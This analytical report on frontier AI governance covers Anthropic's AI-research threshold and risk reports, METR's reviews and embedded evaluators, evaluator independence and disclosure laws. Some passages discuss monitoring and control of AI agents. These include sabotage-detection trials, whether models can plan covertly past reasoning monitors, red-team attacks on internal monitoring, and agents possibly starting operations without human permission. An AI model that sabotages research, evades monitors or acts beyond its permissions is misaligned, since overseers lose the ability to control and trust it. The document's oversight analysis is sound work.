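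OpenAI gives a date for the automated researcher but not for the safeguards it would need. The company acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its own successors, and that it can't assume safety will keep pace. It promises to slow or stop work on any system it can't sufficiently safeguard, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

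Anthropic's roadmap sets dates for its safety goals but no target for automating AI research, and it does not require further automation to wait for the security improvements due in July 2027.

### Should automation wait for safety goals?

Many people in the industry want some link between automating AI research and making progress on safety. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. By Park's count, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic would also like a way to slow or briefly halt frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. A company could act on these views by naming the safety goals it must meet before automating more of its research.

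OpenAI makes a serious argument against waiting. An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so delaying one would delay the other. This is a good reason to let agents do safety work early, but a much weaker reason to let them do everything else at the same time. The argument also makes it more important to report safety and capability work separately, a split that is now missing. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a company is using its agents as the argument assumes.

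An automation index would also make a bad trigger. If a company had to stop at 50 per cent, it would have a strong incentive to classify doubtful tasks as merely collaborative. Anthropic's old policy created a similar temptation by tying heavy obligations to a threshold that the company itself assessed.

Restricting a single model may not slow a company's research much, as OpenAI found in August. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required it to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The restriction may still have served its purpose of containing a risky model.

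Safety goals would probably work better if they were tied to what agents have permission to do. A company could promise, for instance, that no agent will start a large training run without a person's approval until the company's monitoring has caught 95 per cent of sabotage attempts in a test conducted by outsiders. This would combine two of the metrics in the March proposal, the list of AI permissions and the trials that check whether oversight catches an agent told to misbehave. The rule would cover every model, and an evaluator inside the company could check the permission settings without deciding whether AI "leads" a task.

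Such a promise would still slow the company down, and its rivals might not do the same. Anthropic cited this collective-action problem when it dropped its stricter policy. A legal requirement would slow every company. OpenAI already thinks companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but that would only oblige them to report it. A rule about permissions would require a company whose monitoring failed the test to keep a person in charge of its training runs.

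## A risk report tested by outside reviewers

Anthropic's safety policy sets an AI-research threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026 the company reported that it had not reached this threshold. On 5 November METR said it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by the middle of July, and on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had now met the threshold. The dispute started with a sentence in a risk report, so it is a good test of how useful those reports are when someone outside the company reads them closely.

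### What the policy requires of a risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and practices as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

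For each main way its models could contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic presents its evidence about what the models can do and tend to do, describes its safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed any of the policy's thresholds. It must estimate absolute risk, so it can't rate a dangerous model as low-risk just because its rivals' models are equally dangerous. It may still use that comparison to justify going ahead, but if the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then pass it to the board and the trust.

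Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Since July 2026 it has had to acknowledge each redaction and try to explain it briefly. The July revision also reduced the number of employees who see the full report. Previously all staff with regular clearance could read it, and now Anthropic promises to show it to at least 200 employees. The company counts on these readers to object if the public version leaves out too much.

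### When outsiders must review it

The policy requires external review only when a report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the AI-research threshold. It must also be "significantly redacted", so that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can declare a report significantly redacted.

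As long as Anthropic claims to be just below the threshold, the policy doesn't require it to let anyone check that claim, even though it is the one outsiders would most want to check.

A change to the policy in April 2026 partly closed the gap. The trust can now ask for an external review of all or part of any risk report, whether or not the two conditions hold. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, but the trust must approve them. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks it should at least do so next time.

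Reviewers must know the field, including how safety tests can mislead. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and their organisation's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their review covers the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the public redactions were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

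These rules do not require Anthropic to answer a reviewer or correct a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports outside the compulsory process, on terms that have varied. For their October review of the August report's misalignment section, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, a power it would not have under the policy's own process. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

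### The AI-research threshold and its rewordings

Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
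- The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be double both.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even faster acceleration.

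Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a typical year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A company at double the baseline rate would therefore gain a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year, not 18.

The threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, but Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize" and has reworded it twice since February. In April the company made what it called mostly clarifying changes, some of them substantive. In July it dealt with a harder case, in which AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI tools doubled it, restoring the old rate. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, since the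 slowdown might go on cancelling out the help from AI.

The argument for the July change is sound, but the timing was poor. The new wording made the threshold harder to cross and took effect on 8 July, a week before the August report's coverage date. Mowshowitz finds the new text harder to parse but acceptable. More broadly, he argues that companies should need a much better reason than they now do to change a rule when an event might soon trigger it.

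### What Anthropic concluded in August

The August report is 186 pages long, and most of its ratings are some version of "low". Its longest argument concerns misaligned models. Anthropic divides the danger into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. Much of the argument, including several of its other claims, depends on the claim that the models probably can't do much covertly, such as planning something complicated without leaving traces in the written reasoning that monitors read.

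Anthropic thought this argument probably still supported a rating of "very low", the rating it had given in February. It instead chose "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported. It also revised its February rating for biological weapons risk from "very low" to "low" after finding that its filters for that risk had not been running on contractors' conversations.

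These ratings are hard to dispute with any precision. Mowshowitz would be inclined to say "medium" for misalignment, but he points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", so he and Anthropic could agree on every fact and still choose different ratings.

On automated research, Anthropic again rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the day after publication, found noticeably less conviction than in February, because the models had begun to max out the company's best task-based tests. One newer test, in which a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, still had some room for higher scores. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent, and an unreleased model, which the report calls Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace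 its researchers would score about 85 per cent, so it concluded that it had not met the threshold in that way.

Anthropic's conclusion on acceleration was a closer call. It said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had begun for reasons other than AI, but thought its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued. The threshold, a doubling of the pace, is meant as an early warning of the scenario Anthropic fears most, in which AI research compounds until a single year brings the equivalent of between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power.

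### "Less than two" or "roughly two"

METR had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

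METR had much better access for the August report, including the private version and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagrees about the threshold, which METR thinks Anthropic may plausibly have crossed by that date.

The private report was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative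 than "less than two".

METR is right about this. Anthropic's public statement would have been accurate whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth in a normal year, a factor of 1.3 gives about 17-fold growth and a factor of 1.97 gives about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. A reader of the public report couldn't tell whether the company was far from its early warning or very close to it. The most useful sentence on the subject was the caveat that the factor could plausibly exceed two, which was shared only privately.

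Secrecy is a weak excuse for the vagueness. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, and it left in the figure of 1.97. Perhaps it had become more relaxed about disclosure by November, but publishing the ratio in August would hardly have helped a competitor either.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. The August conclusion may therefore have been correct, and METR's objection was to how comfortable it sounded.

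### How METR measured the pace

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

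METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stresses that this estimate is uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters about as much as the noise in the data.

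The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its models' abilities. If so, the later improvement is exaggerated, and the true acceleration is smaller than METR's headline estimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the combined trend a worse guide to Anthropic's own progress.

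Including unreleased models has the opposite effect. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at the public models could still have seen a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace.

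Outsiders are in an even worse position to work out what caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress for a while without AI doing any of the research. METR also thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent.

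That guess matters because Anthropic's threshold requires only that it be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI contributes about 0.7 and progress without it would run at about 1.2 times the old pace. AI alone would not have doubled the pace, but 80 per cent would easily count as a substantial part.

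In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) goes further than METR's reviewers and reads the public findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted assessment. Her view doesn't necessarily contradict that of the researchers who lean toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, since she was writing in November about progress over the year ending in October.

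Cotra also checks whether a doubling is believable given what Anthropic's staff say about their own work.

1. Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour.
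3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, and Cotra settles on about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. This matches her estimate and gives it some support, although she calls the estimate very uncertain and self-reports like these are unreliable. The model also allows a wide range of results. If labour mattered less than computing power for experiments, researchers would need a much larger speed-up to double the overall pace.

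### Two statements in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks. Its registration statement, which describes the company and its risks to investors, discussed the threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
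| 2 November | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold |

The last two can both be true, although they look contradictory. The system card is about a single model, which Anthropic also thought was not close to replacing all of its researchers, while the filing is about the company's rate of progress. Anthropic said it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it refers to a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects.

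Suppose, for example, that Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the baseline, judging by its finished models, and that early results from its next models suggest 2.3. The company would have met the threshold because it expects the pace to more than double, even though neither Mythos 5.2 nor any other existing model would have met it.

Using forecasts is sensible for an early warning. A benchmark score appears only after the research behind a model is done, so by the time the scores prove that progress has doubled, Anthropic may be months further into its research. The company told investors that much of its evidence comes from such lagging indicators. But a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement, and Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

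It is also odd that investors heard about the determination first. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company had good reason to be careful in the filing, because investors can sue over misleading statements in a registration statement, and there is no comparable penalty for a vague sentence in a risk report. But a company selling shares may also want to tell buyers that its research is speeding up. Neither motive shows that the determination was wrong.

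METR may have influenced Anthropic, but the dates don't establish it. Anthropic stated in its 2 November filing, three days before METR published, that the threshold might be imminent. However, METR's staff had been working inside the company since August.

### What meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to do

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do about AI that reaches the threshold, but reaching it doesn't trigger a pause. In the August report, the company said it planned to finish the main items by the time its models reached the threshold. These items largely repeat the roadmap's goals on security research, monitoring, alignment and jailbreaks.

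Anthropic had not finished every item on the list by 10 November, when the "eyes on everything" monitoring goal was still open. Anthropic could reply that it isn't late because its existing models have not reached the threshold. That is a fair reading of the text, but the company has little time left if it expects its next models to reach the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the list would be inadequate even if Anthropic completed every item.

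The same distinction between models and pace makes it unclear whether external review is required. The list promises risk reports "subject to external review", but a footnote says the list is an overview and creates no separate commitments. The detailed rule applies when a report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic says it has met the threshold based on its expectations about future models. It could therefore argue that review isn't compulsory for its next report, due by mid-February 2027. That would be a poor reason to skip one, and the trust could request a review anyway.

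The determination is also relevant to the policy's two promises to delay development, which apply once Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model. Both promises also depend on what competitors are doing, so the determination does not automatically trigger either one. It also does not bind Anthropic to the stricter measures that the company recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. For now, the clearest consequence of crossing the threshold is that Anthropic must explain itself in more detail.

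### The evidence readers couldn't see

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

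Anthropic's reason for the redactions is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets. If the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, publishing it could help other companies speed up theirs, and faster progress across the industry is the danger that METR was trying to measure. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider who can't see the material can't tell how much of it Anthropic withheld to protect the public and how much to protect that lead.

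The redacted evidence was also central to the argument. The index shows readers that Anthropic's models are improving faster, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. According to Mowshowitz, it also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and according to Zinner, the forecasts for future models. The threshold depends on all three, because Anthropic has to judge whether automation plausibly explains the doubling, whether the acceleration will grow, and what its next models will do. The public can therefore partly check the pace but has to trust METR or Anthropic on most of the rest.

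Full publication might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. But other experts could have debated those interpretations and checked METR's judgement. Such checks matter because METR depends on AI companies for access and, as its home page acknowledges, for free use of their models.

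Despite these limits, the August report's claim of "Not yet by a factor of 2" was specific enough for METR to respond with a number of its own, which it could not have done with a rating of "low". Anthropic also allowed the criticism to be published. However, METR needed the private report to find the problem, and anyone who read only the public sentence would have found nothing wrong with it.

Anthropic could disclose more without revealing the methods behind its forecast. It could publish the acceleration it forecasts as a single range, with the date by which it expects to reach it. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to work inside the company, and they could then confirm that the range matches the internal forecasts. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if METR could not have gained access otherwise. He also backs journalist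 Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full evidence. METR saw and published only what Anthropic agreed to, whereas a subpoena would not depend on the company's consent.

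## Evaluators who see what is not published

Some of the evidence behind a safety report is too sensitive to publish, so the public has to rely on someone who has read it. METR read such evidence when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report in October 2026. The private version included real examples of worrying model behaviour and of how the company's monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that after reading these examples, METR thought two ways for a model to sabotage safety research were riskier than the public text suggested, and the monitoring was weaker.

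METR still agreed that the overall risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Readers who had only the public version would have felt safer than the evidence justified, and they couldn't have discovered this themselves.

### Who could read the evidence

A company can share a sensitive finding without publishing it by telling a government, showing it to a few researchers, or letting an intermediary read everything and publish conclusions. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 accepted part of this idea. They may withhold information whose release would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, but they also promised to share it with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", as quoted in *What information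 should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025).

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: the public, trusted experts, and nobody outside the company. A company would share information more widely only when it is highly confident that this won't spread dangerous knowledge or draw attention to it. That rule is sensible for anything close to a recipe for a weapon, but it would be too cautious for a finding such as Anthropic's eleven months of unfiltered contractor chats, which the public had good reason to know about once the company had fixed the problem.

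A duty to publish every alarming result can also lead a company to run fewer tests. A private channel to evaluators weakens that incentive, but it also spares the company the embarrassment that makes public goals work, so it should supplement publication rather than replace it. METR already provides such a channel on a small scale, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) draws partly on incidents that companies reported to it privately.

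Companies will share confidential information only with evaluators who can protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are necessary because an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

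### One report on four companies

METR tried acting as an intermediary for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which unpublished facts could appear publicly, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

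The companies could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. But a company could remove or anonymise any unpublished fact about itself, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

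Each company could also leave silently at any point before it approved its evidence. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. The companies with the most alarming private reports would have had the most reason to leave, so the option could make the industry look safer than it is. However, the four competitors might not have agreed to take part without it.

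METR acknowledges that it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. Most careful authors would do the same. Its decision not to invite comparisons between companies was a greater loss to the public, because a regulator or customer may particularly want to know whose safeguards are weakest. One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments. It tentatively plans another round for late 2026.

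### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, which brings them closer to the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit a team of them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei says the evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products.

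Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 lists exceptions to this access, including customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could accidentally leak the architecture, and thinks the architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. The six are also kept separate from the rest of METR.

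Anthropic's other evaluators have less access so far. In October, SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, was reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. For its pilot review of the February edition, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 further pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. However, Anthropic could veto or redact the result. The consulting company Accenture will test models and safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

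The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives the idea some official backing. Anthropic says the companies that signed it pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to his own. This pledge is weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could partner with an auditor and show it very little.

In September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each assessor the access that OpenAI thinks the assessment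 needs. METR's first project, for example, concentrates on a single large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

### Who pays

Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close to this standard. Most of its funding comes from donations, and it refuses any from employees of frontier developers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. However, METR relies on a large amount of free model use. Donations can evidently support a serious evaluator, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

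Transluce, another non-profit, received 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue from donations by AI companies' employees (32 per cent from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees). Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to publish such figures every year, gives funders no editorial control, and bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. These are good rules, but Transluce would still lose almost a third of its revenue if its work offended its Anthropic donors and they stopped giving.

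Accenture is the hardest case. Anthropic pays it directly for its work, and Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or governments should pay evaluators, and that it is paying because neither source of funding exists yet.

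Companies also pay their financial auditors, and Accenture has many other clients. But financial auditors work under legal rules on independence and established standards for what they must examine. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Gyges thinks METR would also fail an accountant's test, for reasons other than money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. But few people know how to tell whether a model is hiding its misbehaviour, and many of them know one another, so excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic might leave a team that is more independent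 but easier to fool. Keeping particular people off particular assessments, as Transluce does, seems a better compromise.

### Who can end the access

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. This is a serious weakness, because evaluators who fear losing access may soften their findings without being asked. The worry is more than hypothetical, since METR has admitted that its relationships with companies affected its judgement calls in the spring.

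There is some evidence on the other side, since METR publicly disputed part of the August risk report three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Anthropic would also look bad if it removed evaluators it had invited so publicly, but only if the public found out. An evaluator should therefore have the right to announce that its access has ended and to explain why. The silent exits in METR's spring pilot let a company withdraw without that embarrassment.

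Short projects create a milder version of the problem. Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI, and OpenAI could choose not to invite back an evaluator it found awkward.

### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. METR is at the third, with the widest access.

| Arrangement | Can the company block publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
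|---|---|---|---|
| METR's spring report on four companies | No, but a company could leave before approving its evidence | Any unpublished information about itself | METR noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Anthropic, level 1 | Yes | Anything, since publication needs its approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, levels 2 and 3 | No | Information in categories set in advance | Whether the removals were reasonable |
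| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo plans two public reports | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |

At levels 2 and 3, Anthropic has the final say on whether a piece of information belongs to one of the categories. The categories are narrower than the general right to redact that Anthropic had for METR's November assessment, but much of what Anthropic removed then could probably count as confidential intellectual property, so the next assessment might have similar gaps.

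Under an unusual restriction, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps misunderstandings and office gossip from becoming published findings, but it also makes it hard to publish a warning from an employee who has no supporting documents. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which would at least tell readers where to be suspicious.

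### Can a small team find the problems?

Gyges considers METR too small for the job. Six people could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts that Anthropic searched after its models' break-ins, so they have to sample such records or rely on AI to search them, much as the company does.

Small teams can still find things that a company has missed. In March a single METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that giving outsiders access is worthwhile, though nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers missed.

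Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, doubts that access alone makes an evaluation credible. According to EconoTimes, she argues that evaluators need expertise suited to the system, and that results are hard to compare when they use different methods. If METR and Accenture reached different conclusions about Anthropic's monitoring, for example, outsiders would need to know whether the two had run the same tests.

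### Whether evaluators may tell a government

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But those examiners report to a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim to be auditing companies or providing meaningful oversight. It has much better access now, but its main power is still to publish. Anthropic presents embedded evaluators as a way to make its accountability "more verifiable" and says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility, which is a more modest claim than the comparison with banks implies and easier to defend.

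Amodei's September commitment gives evaluators the job of reporting incidents but does not specify who should receive the reports. Suppose an evaluator found a dangerous flaw, and the company refused to fix it and redacted the details. The evaluator could tell the public that something important was missing, but officials would need the details to act. The Seoul promise to share sensitive information with governments doesn't solve this because it applies to the companies, not their evaluators.

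METR already has contacts in government. Its president gave written testimony to the US Senate in September, and it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, but those contacts don't entitle it to pass on a company's secrets. A company could explicitly permit its evaluators to take unredacted evidence of a grave and urgent danger to a named agency. Managers might then be more guarded around them, which is a real problem while the arrangement is voluntary. Limiting the permission to grave dangers would reduce that problem, and a legal duty to admit evaluators, which Amodei now supports, would make it harder for a company to shut them out in response.

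Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for evaluators. It is due to cover evaluators' funding, the access they need and how to protect their independence. As of late November, Anthropic's roadmap still listed the proposal as outstanding.

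## What the law requires companies to publish

Companies still decide whether to admit evaluators, but the law now requires them to publish some of their safety information. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act.

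The two state laws are very similar. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats whole clauses of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No | Yes for new models, from 2027 for existing ones |
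| Who has the main duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of the most advanced models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, reasons for changing it, and a report with each new model | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
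| What goes only to an authority | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | The same | Full framework and model reports, incident reports, and technical documents on request |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

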